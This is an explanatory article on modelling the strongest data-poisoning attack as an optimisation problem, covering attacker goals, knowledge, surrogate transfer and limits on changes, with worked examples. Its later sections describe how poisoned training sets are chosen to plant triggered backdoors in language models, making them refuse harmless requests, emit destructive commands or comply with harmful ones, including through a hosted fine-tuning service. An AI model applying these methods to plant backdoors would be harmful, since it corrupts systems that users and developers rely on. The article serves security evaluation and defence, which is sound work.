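# Modelling the strongest data-poisoning attack as an optimisation problem

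## What the optimisation problem says and where it came from

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes or adds training data so that the model trained on it serves their goal. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them. To estimate how much harm poisoning could do to a model, researchers in this field specify what the attacker wants, knows and can change, then search for the set of samples that best serves the attacker's goal. Tampering with a few samples at random would usually underestimate the harm, because an attacker who knows the system can pick more damaging ones.

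### How a model learns, and how outsiders' data gets in

Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, is a simple example of a learning system. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes how it turns each app into a long list of zeros and ones. Each entry, or *feature*, records whether a particular string is present in the app's files, such as a permission to send text messages or a call that reads the phone's identifier. Each app in the *training data* also has a *label*, +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app.

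The model is a linear function, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, with one weight in $w$ for each feature and a constant $b$. Drebin flags an app as malware when $f(x)$ is zero or more. Finding good values for $w$ and $b$ requires a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's outputs disagree with the labels. Drebin uses the hinge loss, which for one sample $x$ with label $y$ equals $\max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))$. A piece of malware that scores 2 adds nothing to the loss. One that scores 0.4 adds 0.6, although it is on the correct side of zero, and one that scores −1 adds 2. The training algorithm minimises the sum of these losses over all the training apps, plus a penalty on large weights that discourages fitting the training data too closely. The values of $w$ and $b$ at the minimum are the *trained model*. A linear classifier trained this way is called a support vector machine, or SVM. Other methods, such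 as clustering, which sorts samples into groups, don't use labels.

Learning of this kind rests on the assumption that the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same distribution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this assumption stationarity. Anyone who can write part of the training data can break it on purpose.

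An attacker can often add to the training data easily. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that she usually cannot access an existing training database but may be able to supply new samples for it. Security researchers, for example, collect malware with honeypots, machines that expose known vulnerabilities so that malware will infect them, and an attacker can send a honeypot whatever she likes. She has less control over the labels. If anti-virus software labels the collected files, she has to build samples that it will label as she needs. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) treats this restriction as part of the attacker's problem.

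Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback, and here they do control the label. PDFRate, an online detector of malware in PDF files, lets users confirm or dispute its verdict on the files they submit. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, observe that a malicious user could gradually degrade such a system by giving wrong answers. A small share of the data can be enough. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages.

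Fewer cases of poisoning have been recorded outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists a few. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it, and a group of extremists submitted wrongly tagged pictures to distort Google's image search. These people seem to have typed and tagged by hand, and nothing in the accounts suggests that any of them solved an optimisation problem. The optimisation problem models a more capable attacker than those on record, which is why it is used in tests.

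### The formula

Muñoz-González and colleagues and, in the same notation, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, define the optimal attack strategy as

$$\mathcal{D}_c^{\star} \in \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)}\ \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)$$

$\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of attack samples the attacker starts with, such as malware files she already has. The prime in $\mathcal{D}_c'$ marks the same samples after her changes, as they enter the training data. The modification space $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ is the collection of all sets of modified samples she can produce. Each member of $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ is a whole set, so she chooses all her samples together. $\theta$ is her knowledge of the data, the features, the learning algorithm and its parameters. The objective $\mathcal{A}$ takes a candidate set and that knowledge and returns a number, which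 is higher when the attack is presumed to be more effective.

The "arg max" of a function is the collection of inputs at which the function reaches its largest value. The star marks the input the attacker picks. The line therefore means that D-c-star is one of the sets with the highest score A among all those the attacker could make from D-c, where she calculates A from what she knows.

A very small learner shows every symbol at work. It takes a list of numbers and reports their mean, and the mean is its entire model. The clean training data consists of eight numbers whose mean is 4, so they sum to 32. An attacker may add two numbers of her choice from the interval [0, 10], and she wants to shift the mean as far as she can in either direction. She makes her numbers from scratch, so $\mathcal{D}_c$ is empty. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings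 Secure?*, expressly allow for this when the samples have no job to do beyond spoiling the result. $\Phi$ contains every pair of numbers from the interval. $\theta$ says that the learner averages, that there are eight clean numbers and that they sum to 32. The objective is the size of the shift, which for added numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathcal{A} = \left|\frac{32 + a + b}{10} - 4\right| = \frac{|a + b - 8|}{10}$$

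Because $a + b$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 20, the shift must be largest at one of these two extremes. Setting both numbers to 10 raises the mean to 5.2, a shift of 1.2, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 3.2, a shift of 0.8. The optimal attack is therefore the pair (10, 10). Two numbers drawn at random from the interval sum to 10 on average, and a pair with that sum moves the mean by only 0.2.

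Now suppose that the eight clean numbers had a mean of 5. Two tens would raise it to 6 and two zeros would lower it to 4. Both shifts have size 1, so the arg max would contain both pairs. The formula uses "∈", "is a member of", because there may be several best attacks, whereas "=" would imply exactly one. Demontis and colleagues write "=", a common shorthand that is harmless if any maximiser will do. The difference can matter when testing a defence, because a test against only the pair of tens doesn't establish whether the defence works against the pair of zeros, which scores just as high.

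The same formula covers evasion, in which the attacker alters a sample that she submits to a finished model, for instance so that malware passes as benign. The model stays fixed, so she can optimise her samples one at a time. In poisoning, the model changes with $\mathcal{D}_c'$ because it learns from the modified samples, so to score a candidate set the attacker has to know what model would result from training on it. This takes one division for the mean, but for a classifier it takes a training run, which is itself an optimisation. The attacker then faces a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another.

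### Who solves it

The system's own designer usually solves the problem, playing the attacker before the system goes into use. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues explain that a designer who only reacts to past attacks remains exposed to the next one. They illustrate this with the arms race in spam filtering. When filters learned to recognise the text of spam, spammers put the text into images. Filter designers added software that reads text from images, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat it.

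In the proactive alternative, the designer identifies the most relevant threats, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures and repeats the process on the new design, all before deployment. The formula is used in the simulation step. It suits the designer because she has the training data and the algorithm, so she can assume an attacker with complete knowledge and look for the worst case, which few real attackers could do.

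A model of the attacker cannot cover features that the designer does not know about or that change later. Biggio and colleagues claim only that it delays attackers, who should need more time, skill and resources to find a new weakness.

### Where the formulation came from

The idea of a worst-case opponent predates the optimisation problem. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) traces it to Kearns and Li, who proved in 1993 that a learner can in general keep its error below $\varepsilon$ only if an adversary chooses less than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training points. For an error of 10%, that limit is about 9% of the data.

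Barreno and colleagues added a taxonomy that nearly all later work builds on. It sorts attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the learner. The second, specificity, runs from attacks on one chosen point to attacks on any point. The third, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which let intrusions pass as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

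They also solved one poisoning problem exactly, and it is closely related to the example with eight numbers. Their learner is an anomaly detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data and treats everything inside as normal. The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers a particular point that starts outside it. The detector retrains only on points it has already accepted, so she has to proceed in steps. At each step, the best place for her to add points is where the line from the mean to her target crosses the surface of the sphere. Adding all her points in the first round would be a mistake, because early points make the mean harder to move later. If the detector starts with $N$ clean points, shifting the sphere's centre by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ attack points. With 100 clean points, that is 172 for one radius and 639 for two. The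 bound assumes that every point arriving after the start is the attacker's, which favours her a good deal.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues applied the approach to the SVM, a widely used classifier. The attacker adds a single point, positioned so that the SVM trained on the enlarged data has the largest possible hinge loss on a separate validation set. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training samples, one added point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error varied a lot when Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack on other random samples. They also gave the attacker the real training data, which they admit is generally unrealistic.

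The general statement followed a year later in the clustering paper by Biggio and colleagues. They represented the attacker's knowledge as a probability distribution $\mu$ over possible pictures $\theta$ of the system, and had her maximise her average score, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}[g(\mathcal{A}';\theta)]$, over the sample sets $\mathcal{A}'$ she could produce. If she knows everything, all the probability sits on one $\theta$ and the average reduces to $g(\mathcal{A}';\theta)$. Xiao and colleagues applied the statement to feature selection, in which a learner keeps some features and discards the rest, and replaced the distribution with a single $\theta$. Muñoz-González and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli, kept that simplification and settled on the notation used above.

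| Work | Applied to | Objective | Starting samples | Modification space | Written as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Clustering | $g$ | $\mathcal{A}$ | $\Omega$ | maximise an expectation |
| Xiao and colleagues | Feature selection | $\mathcal{W}$ | $\mathcal{A}$ | $\Phi$ | max, subject to a constraint |
| Demontis and colleagues | Evasion of malware detection | $\mathcal{W}$ | $\mathcal{A}$ | $\Omega$ | = arg max |
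| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Poisoning of classifiers | $\mathcal{A}$ | $\mathcal{D}_c$ | $\Phi$ | ∈ arg max |
| Biggio and Roli | Evasion and poisoning | $\mathcal{A}$ | $\mathcal{D}_c$ | $\Phi$ | ∈ arg max |

The same letter can mean different things in different papers. $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of samples in the first three rows and the objective in the last two. Demontis and colleagues use $\Phi$ for the function that turns an app into features, and Xiao and colleagues use $\Omega$ for the penalty on large weights. In their later survey, Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's changes as a perturbation $\delta$ chosen from an admissible set $\Delta$, and they use $\theta$ for the parameters of the trained model instead of what the attacker knows.

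## Choosing the attacker's objective and knowledge

Before running the optimisation, an evaluator has to specify what the attacker wants and knows. Both are guesses about someone who may not exist yet, and different guesses produce different attacks on the same model.

### Goals and kinds of error

The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues provides two of the choices. The first is whether the attacker wants to make the system unusable (an *availability* goal) or to get particular inputs through while the system keeps working normally for everyone else (an *integrity* goal). The second is the attack's specificity, meaning whether errors on any samples will do (*indiscriminate*) or the attacker cares about a given set, such as one user's mail (*targeted*). The taxonomy also has a privacy goal, but Biggio and Roli list no attack through training data under it.

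Muñoz-González and colleagues added a distinction between *generic* errors, where any wrong class serves the attacker, and *specific* errors, where she needs a particular wrong class. The distinction matters only with three or more classes. A digit recogniser can misread an 8 as any of nine other digits, but a detector that sorts files into malware and benign can only mistake a malware file for a benign one. Some papers on attacks against finished models use "targeted" for specific errors, so readers have to check how each paper uses the term.

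To score generic errors, the attacker trains the model on the poisoned data and measures its loss on separate validation data with the true labels:

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta) = L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}, w^\star), \qquad w^\star \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c',\, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data, $w^\star$ is the parameters that training produces, and $\mathcal{L}$ is what the learner minimises, including any penalty on large weights. $L$ is the loss without that penalty. The attacker's samples affect the score only through $w^\star$. How to compute $w^\star$ is covered with the methods for classifiers.

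For specific errors, she copies the validation data and replaces the labels with the ones she wants the model to give. The copy is $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}'$, and the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta) = -L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}', w^\star)$$

The minus sign is there because a low loss on her labels means that the model gives the answers she wants, while the arg max looks for high scores. Suppose that the validation data is one image of an 8 and that she wants the model to read it as a 3. The loss is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. She compares two sets of attack samples, which lead to these models:

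| | Probability of 8 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 5 | Generic score, $L$ with label 8 | Specific score, $-L$ with label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.61 | −0.36 |
| Set 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.30 | −1.61 |

An attacker who wants any error picks set 2, which makes the correct answer least likely, while one who wants the image classified as a 3 picks set 1. Without the minus sign, the second attacker's scores for sets 1 and 2 would be 0.36 and 1.61, and the arg max would be set 2, whose model classifies the image as a 5.

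She can leave some labels in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}'$ as they were. The objective then also rewards her for keeping the model correct on those samples, which is how the formula expresses an integrity goal. By choosing the samples and their labels, an evaluator can write down quite different aims:

| What the attacker wants | Type of goal | Validation samples | Labels | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
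| As many errors as possible | availability, indiscriminate, generic | all digits | true | $L$ |
| Any errors on 8s | availability, targeted, generic | 8s only | true | $L$ |
| 8s read as 3s, whatever happens to other digits | availability, targeted, specific | 8s only | 3 | $-L$ |
| 8s read as 3s, other digits unaffected | integrity, targeted, specific | all digits | 3 for the 8s, true for the rest | $-L$ |

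Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the attacks in the first and third rows on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability for each class. They trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. The generic attack nearly doubled the overall error rate with a poisoning fraction below 6%, with errors spread across all ten digits. The specific attack, with a fraction below 4%, raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were classified as 3s. Error rates on the other digits barely rose.

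If a tenth of the images are 8s, raising the error rate on them by 30 percentage points adds only about three points to the overall error rate. An evaluator who plots only the overall rate could therefore miss how severe the attack is. The paper's plot for the specific attack counts errors against the attacker's labels, so a falling curve means the attack is succeeding.

Backdoors need another objective. A backdoor is an integrity attack that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a *trigger*, such as a fixed phrase, that the attacker has chosen. Loss on ordinary validation data would hardly register it. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, instead score a set $S$ of poisoned examples by its attack success rate, the share of held-out inputs with the trigger on which the poisoned model shows the target behaviour. They write the attacker's choice as

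$$S^\star = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P},\ |S| = k} R(S)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a pool of candidate examples, $k$ is the number she may add and $R$ is the success rate. This is the familiar problem with a modification space that contains every choice of $k$ examples from the pool. For nine examples out of 900, that is about $10^{21}$ sets.

The experiments used LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in three settings where the attacker wanted the model to refuse harmless requests, answer them with a destructive command, or comply with harmful requests. Within these settings, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples were fixed, but the success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were used. A test with randomly chosen examples could easily have produced a rate near the bottom of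 that range.

### Why the score leaves out the attack samples

All these objectives measure the model on data the attacker has not touched, because she wants to spoil the output on other people's data and counting her own samples would bias the measurement. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) make this argument about clustering in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, and it also holds for classifiers.

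The bias can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a dataset has 95 clean samples and five attack samples with wrong labels. Under the first attack, the model learns none of the wrong labels and classifies every clean sample correctly. Its error rate over all 100 samples, measured against the labels in the data, is 5%, although the attack did no harm. Under the second attack, the model learns all five wrong labels and misclassifies four clean samples as a result. Its error rate over all 100 samples is 4%, so the harmless attack would rank as the stronger one. The error rates on the clean samples alone are 0% and 4.2%, which rank the attacks correctly.

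### Why the effectiveness is only presumed

The objective stands in for the damage a real attack would do, and it can fail to match that damage in several ways.

The search needs a loss in place of the error rate because the error rate changes in jumps. Moving an attack sample slightly usually changes no classifications, so the error rate gives the search no direction to follow. To check this substitution, Muñoz-González and colleagues moved one attack point across a two-dimensional example with three classes and plotted the log loss and the error rate. The log loss followed the error rate well in that example.

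The attack that maximises validation loss may not cause the most errors, though, especially when the loss has no upper limit. Suppose ten validation samples are all correctly classified with zero hinge loss. One attack pushes a single sample so far to the wrong side that $yf(x) = -9$, giving a loss of 10. Another pushes four samples just onto the wrong side, to $yf(x) = -0.5$, for a total loss of 6. Maximising the loss selects the first attack, although it causes only one error.

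Stand-ins that take less compute carry a larger risk. Muhamed and colleagues tested TRAK, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each training example contributes to an outcome. They ranked poison sets by the sum of these estimates, measured the ten highest-ranked sets and kept the best. When they enlarged the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 on SmolLM-360M, a small language model, the estimated scores rose but the measured success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The larger search had found sets that scored well because of errors in the estimate. Summing individual contributions also ignores how examples interact. In one setting, the best single example repeated four times had a success rate of 0%, while a set of four that the researchers built up by measuring every possible addition reached 76%.

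Validation data also differs from the data the model will later be used on. The attacker fits her poisoning samples to the validation set, so the error rate on that set is a biased estimate of the error rate on other data. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore report results on a third set of samples that the attack did not use. An evaluator should do the same, and someone judging a test should check which set the published figure comes from.

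If an evaluator guesses the attacker's goal wrongly, more data can't correct the mistake. For a bank that reads handwritten amounts, misreading a 1 as a 7 is more dangerous than scattered errors, and a high score under the generic objective would be a poor measure of that danger. The evaluator can at least test several objectives and report the assumed goal with each result.

### What the attacker knows

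The attacker calculates her objective from $\theta$, which Muñoz-González and colleagues divide into four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, w)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature set, which for Drebin is the list of strings the detector looks for. $\mathcal{M}$ is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises. $w$ stands for the parameters, in which Biggio and Roli include settings chosen before training, such as the size of the penalty on large weights. A hat marks a component that the attacker has to estimate, so $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is a surrogate dataset, ideally drawn from the same source as the real one.

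| Case | Data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | $\mathcal{D}$ | $\mathcal{X}$ | $\mathcal{M}$ | $w$ |
| Surrogate data | $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ | $\mathcal{X}$ | $\mathcal{M}$ | $\hat{w}$ |
| Surrogate learner, as Muñoz-González and colleagues define it | $\mathcal{D}$ | $\mathcal{X}$ | $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ | $\hat{w}$ |
| Surrogate learner, as Biggio and Roli define it | $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ | $\mathcal{X}$ | $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ | $\hat{w}$ |
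| "Zero knowledge" | $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ | $\hat{\mathcal{X}}$ | $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ | $\hat{w}$ |

The two definitions of the surrogate-learner case are easy to confuse because both are abbreviated LK-SL. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume the attacker has the true training data and lacks only the algorithm, as might happen when a company trains on a public dataset. Biggio and Roli assume the attacker has neither. A result under the first, easier definition shows that an attack still works when the algorithm changes, but not that it works when the data changes as well.

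Both papers also apply this case to an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but can't solve the optimisation problem for it. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are an example because their output changes in jumps and has no usable gradient. The attacker can optimise her poisoning samples against a smoother model and hope they work on the forest.

Biggio and Roli explain that "zero knowledge" is a misnomer. An attacker who can only query a system still knows what the system is for, and so roughly what kind of data its owners trained it on. She must also know something about the features. For example, if a malware detector analyses how programs behave when they run, adding code that never runs will change nothing. Biggio and Roli therefore put hats on all four components rather than omitting any.

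In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) examined supposedly black-box attacks on trained image classifiers. They found that the attackers had often used the target's training dataset or its number of classes without acknowledging it, which inflated the reported success on unknown models. The finding concerns evasion, but poisoning studies make similar assumptions. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

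Stating each component of the attacker's knowledge is safer than relying on a label, because readers who disagree with an assumption can see exactly what to change. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) do this for the data. Their attacker holds 10% of the benign and 10% of the malicious files in the victim's initial training set, and trains surrogate models on them. For one of their datasets, that is about 4,100 benign and 450 malicious apps. They justify the assumption by noting that information on common software and well-known malware is partly public.

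### An attacker who is unsure

A surrogate replaces each unknown component with a single guess. The 2013 formulation by Biggio and colleagues, with its distribution $\mu$ over $\theta$, allows for several guesses at once. In the later notation it reads

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)\right]$$

With a finite number of possible systems, the average is the sum of the scores $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta_i)$, each weighted by the system's probability $\mu(\theta_i)$. Under perfect knowledge, only the true system's term remains, so the average equals the ordinary objective. Biggio and colleagues measure the attacker's uncertainty by the entropy of $\mu$, which is zero under perfect knowledge and one bit when two systems are equally likely.

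The example of the learner that reports a mean shows how uncertainty affects the attack. The learner again has eight clean numbers, and the attacker adds two numbers from the interval [0, 10]. This time she wants the reported mean to be exactly 5, and she scores an attack as minus the squared difference between the reported mean and 5. She doesn't know whether the mean of the clean numbers is 4 or 4.5, and thinks both equally likely.

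| Numbers added | Result if the clean mean is 4 | Result if the clean mean is 4.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | mean 5.0, score 0 | mean 5.4, score −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 8 and 8 | mean 4.8, score −0.04 | mean 5.2, score −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 7 and 7 | mean 4.6, score −0.16 | mean 5.0, score 0 | −0.08 |

Two nines are perfect if the clean mean is 4, and two sevens are perfect in the other scenario. Two eights are best in neither, but they have the highest average score of any pair. As the attacker becomes more confident that the clean mean is 4, the best total for her two numbers rises from 16 to 17 at a probability of 75%, and to 18 at certainty, which is the perfect-knowledge attack.

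An attacker with a single surrogate dataset acts as if she were certain that it matches the real data. If her surrogate data has a mean of 4 and the real data has a mean of 4.5, she adds two points with a value of 9 and misses her target by 0.4, whereas the hedged attack misses by 0.2.

Hedging helps her only because she squares each miss, which makes one large miss worse than two small ones with the same total. If her score were minus the unsquared distance, every pair with a sum from 14 to 18 would average −0.2, and hedging would gain her nothing. An evaluator who models uncertainty therefore has to consider the objective and the distribution together.

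If the attacker knew the true clean mean before choosing, she would score 0 in both scenarios, compared with −0.04 for the best hedge. Learning $\theta$ first can never lower her average score, provided she finds the true maximum each time, which practical searches may fail to do. This is the argument for giving the attacker perfect knowledge in worst-case tests. For feature selection, a theorem shows a difference between attackers who see the data and those who don't.

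Few studies use the average. It requires a separate training run for each scenario and candidate set, and the formula doesn't specify the probabilities, so the evaluator has to choose them. Biggio and colleagues themselves derive only attacks with perfect knowledge. Later studies mostly build a single surrogate and then test whether the attack still works on the real system.

### Transfer from a surrogate to the real system

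An attack *transfers* if samples optimised against one model also damage another. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this for poisoning on two datasets, one of emails and one of ransomware and benign programs. They believed they were the first to do so. On 100 samples from each dataset, they trained two linear classifiers and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The attacker had the true training data and added up to 20 samples, optimised against each classifier in turn.

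With perfect knowledge and control of about 15% of the email training data, the attacker pushed the error rate up to 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. Samples made for one linear classifier did nearly as much harm to the other. They harmed the network less, though still noticeably, and samples made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

Transfer failed in both directions in a smaller experiment on digits. Samples made for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, and samples made for that network harmed logistic regression no more than random label changes did. This is weak evidence that convolutional networks resist transfer, because the attacker had only ten samples among about 1,000, and even samples optimised directly against the network barely raised its error rate.

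Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out why some surrogates serve better than others. Let $g$ be the gradient of the real model's validation loss with respect to an attack sample, which points in the direction in which moving the sample raises the loss fastest. The attacker may move the sample by a distance $\varepsilon$. She can't see $g$, so she follows the surrogate's gradient $\hat{g}$ and makes the move $\hat{\delta} = \varepsilon\, \hat{g} / \lVert \hat{g} \rVert$. For a small move, the real model's loss then rises by about

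$$\hat{\delta}^\top g = \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. With perfect knowledge the angle is zero and the rise is $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of the damage that carries over. At an angle of 60 degrees she achieves half of it, and at 90 degrees none. The factor $\lVert g \rVert$ depends only on the real model. It tends to be smaller for a strongly regularised model, one with a heavy penalty on large weights, and such a model should be harder to poison whichever surrogate she uses.

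They tested this by adding poison to 500 images of the digits 8 and 9, up to a poisoning fraction of 20%, on ten random splits. The surrogates were four kinds of classifier, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The targets also included random forests and neural networks. When the attacker had perfect knowledge, the weakly regularised version was more vulnerable for all four kinds, with p-values of 0.02 or less. Across pairs of models, the cosine correlated with the share of the damage that transferred.

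The best surrogates were generally those with about the same regularisation as the target. An outside attacker would have to estimate the target's regularisation, but an evaluator knows it and can match it. The evaluator also has both models, so they can measure the cosine directly. Random forests resisted the attack well, as did neural networks when the samples were made for strongly regularised linear models. In a second experiment, with 300 photographs of faces for training, samples from strongly and weakly regularised surrogates transferred about equally well, which Demontis and colleagues attributed to the small training sets.

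In some pairs, the surrogate attack did more damage than the attack on the real model. The formula can't account for this, since a cosine never exceeds 1. Demontis and colleagues explain that the search on the real model can get stuck at a poor local maximum, while a search on a smoother surrogate may find a better one. A perfect-knowledge test that uses a single search can therefore find a less damaging attack than a test with less knowledge, so it makes sense to run both.

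Recent studies of large networks mostly concern backdoors. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a surrogate to choose which wrong label the victim should give each class of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the researchers changed the surrogate's architecture and training procedure but not the victim's. The success rate stayed within 3.28% of that achieved with a matching surrogate, and within 1% in 18 of 25 settings. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), poisoned data made with one image network also transferred well to three others of different designs. Both results suggest that hiding an image classifier's architecture gives little protection against a backdoor. They don't establish what happens when the attacker also lacks the data.

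The evidence from language models is more mixed. Muhamed and colleagues chose poison sets for LLaMA-3-8B and used them unchanged to poison nine other models. For each model, they compared the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models in the refusal setting, six in the harmful-compliance setting and four in the destructive-command setting. A fair coin gives six or more heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the advantage of chosen sets carries over to other models. Those models may still be vulnerable, because random sets can implant a backdoor too.

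Transfer from small training runs to large ones of the same model worked better. A predictor was trained on about 1,500 small runs to estimate which sets would succeed. It was used to pick about ten sets for full runs with more clean data, more poisoned examples and longer training, and the best of these was kept.

| Setting | Random sets, average | Best set found with TRAK | Best set found with the predictor |
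|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| Destructive command | 29% | 43% | 69% |
| Harmful compliance | 34% | 56% | 58% |

The comparison with random sets exaggerates the gain because it compares an average with the best of about ten. The comparison with TRAK is fairer and still shows large gains in two of the three settings. Evaluators can use runs that need little compute to narrow down the candidates before starting any that need a lot.

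The same study shows that an attacker needs to know little of $\theta$ if she can measure her objective through trial runs instead of calculating it from the model. The researchers poisoned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a service that let them train and query it without seeing its weights or gradients. After 200 trial runs, which included the clean data, their best set had a success rate of 72%. Random sets averaged 16%, and the best of them reached 46%.

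An evaluator who knows every component of $\theta$ can still misjudge an attack if the test trains the model slightly differently from the real system. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data while keeping the poison sets fixed. When each training step used all the data, the attack's success rate dropped to 0%. When each step used a small random batch, as is usual in practice, it reached up to 71% for some random seeds, which determine the order of the batches. An attacker can hardly know the victim's seed, so a distribution over $\theta$ describes her knowledge better than a single guess. An evaluator can approximate this distribution by repeating the training with several seeds and reporting the average and the worst case.

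## Setting the limits on what the attacker may change

Once an evaluator has chosen the attacker's objective and knowledge, the strength of the attack depends on the modification space $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$. Testing the same model against an attacker who may add one sample and against one who may add a thousand would give very different results, even if both attackers had the same objective and knowledge.

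### The limits that make up the space

Evaluators define $\Phi$ by stating several limits rather than by listing its members. $\Phi$ contains every set of modified attack samples that satisfies all of those limits.

One limit is on the number of samples, which Biggio and colleagues set in their clustering paper by letting the attacker add at most $m$. Allowing fewer than $m$ matters because adding all of them could overshoot her target. Suppose the attacker of the learner that reports a mean can add only tens, and wants to move the mean of the eight clean numbers from 4 to exactly 5.2. Two tens do this, while three give 5.64, so with a limit of three she can reach her target only if she is allowed to stop at two.

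A *box* gives each feature its own lower and upper bound, written $x_{\text{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\text{ub}}$. Pixels have natural bounds, such as 0 and 255. Biggio and Roli also use the box to stop the attacker from changing part of an image, by setting both bounds of each pixel in that part to its original value. They describe this for evasion, but it works the same way for poisoning.

Other features have no natural bounds. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of a spam filter that counts words, where no count has an effective upper limit. The evaluator then has to choose a limit. Biggio and colleagues use the smallest box that contains all the clean data, and Xiao and colleagues cap the keyword counts in their PDF files. The choice affects the result a good deal. Frederickson and colleagues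 repeated an experiment by Xiao and colleagues and found that the best attack point was on the edge of the box. They could find nothing in the application that justified putting the edge there.

If the attack samples have a job to do, such as spam that must still carry its message, the evaluator can also limit how far each may move from its original. For original samples $x_i$ and modified samples $x_i'$, Biggio and colleagues require that

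$$\max_i \lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert_2 \le d_{\max}$$

so the sample that moves furthest may move at most $d_{\max}$. Every sample has the full allowance to itself. The distance here is Euclidean, and a different distance would give a different space for the same $d_{\max}$. Take an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 1. Under the Euclidean distance, the attacker can change 100 pixels by 0.1 each. If the limit applies to the sum of the changes, she can change 100 pixels by only 0.01 each. If it applies to the largest change of any one pixel, she can replace the whole image. Biggio and Roli note that limits on the sum lead to attacks that change a few pixels a lot, which looks like speckling, while the other two lead to faint changes across the image.

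A distance only approximates what the attacker needs to preserve. For example, changing one instruction can break a program, while adding thousands that never run may leave it working.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, distinguish attackers who can change only the labels, only the features, or both. For example, user feedback may give an attacker control of the labels alone, while a honeypot may give control of the features.

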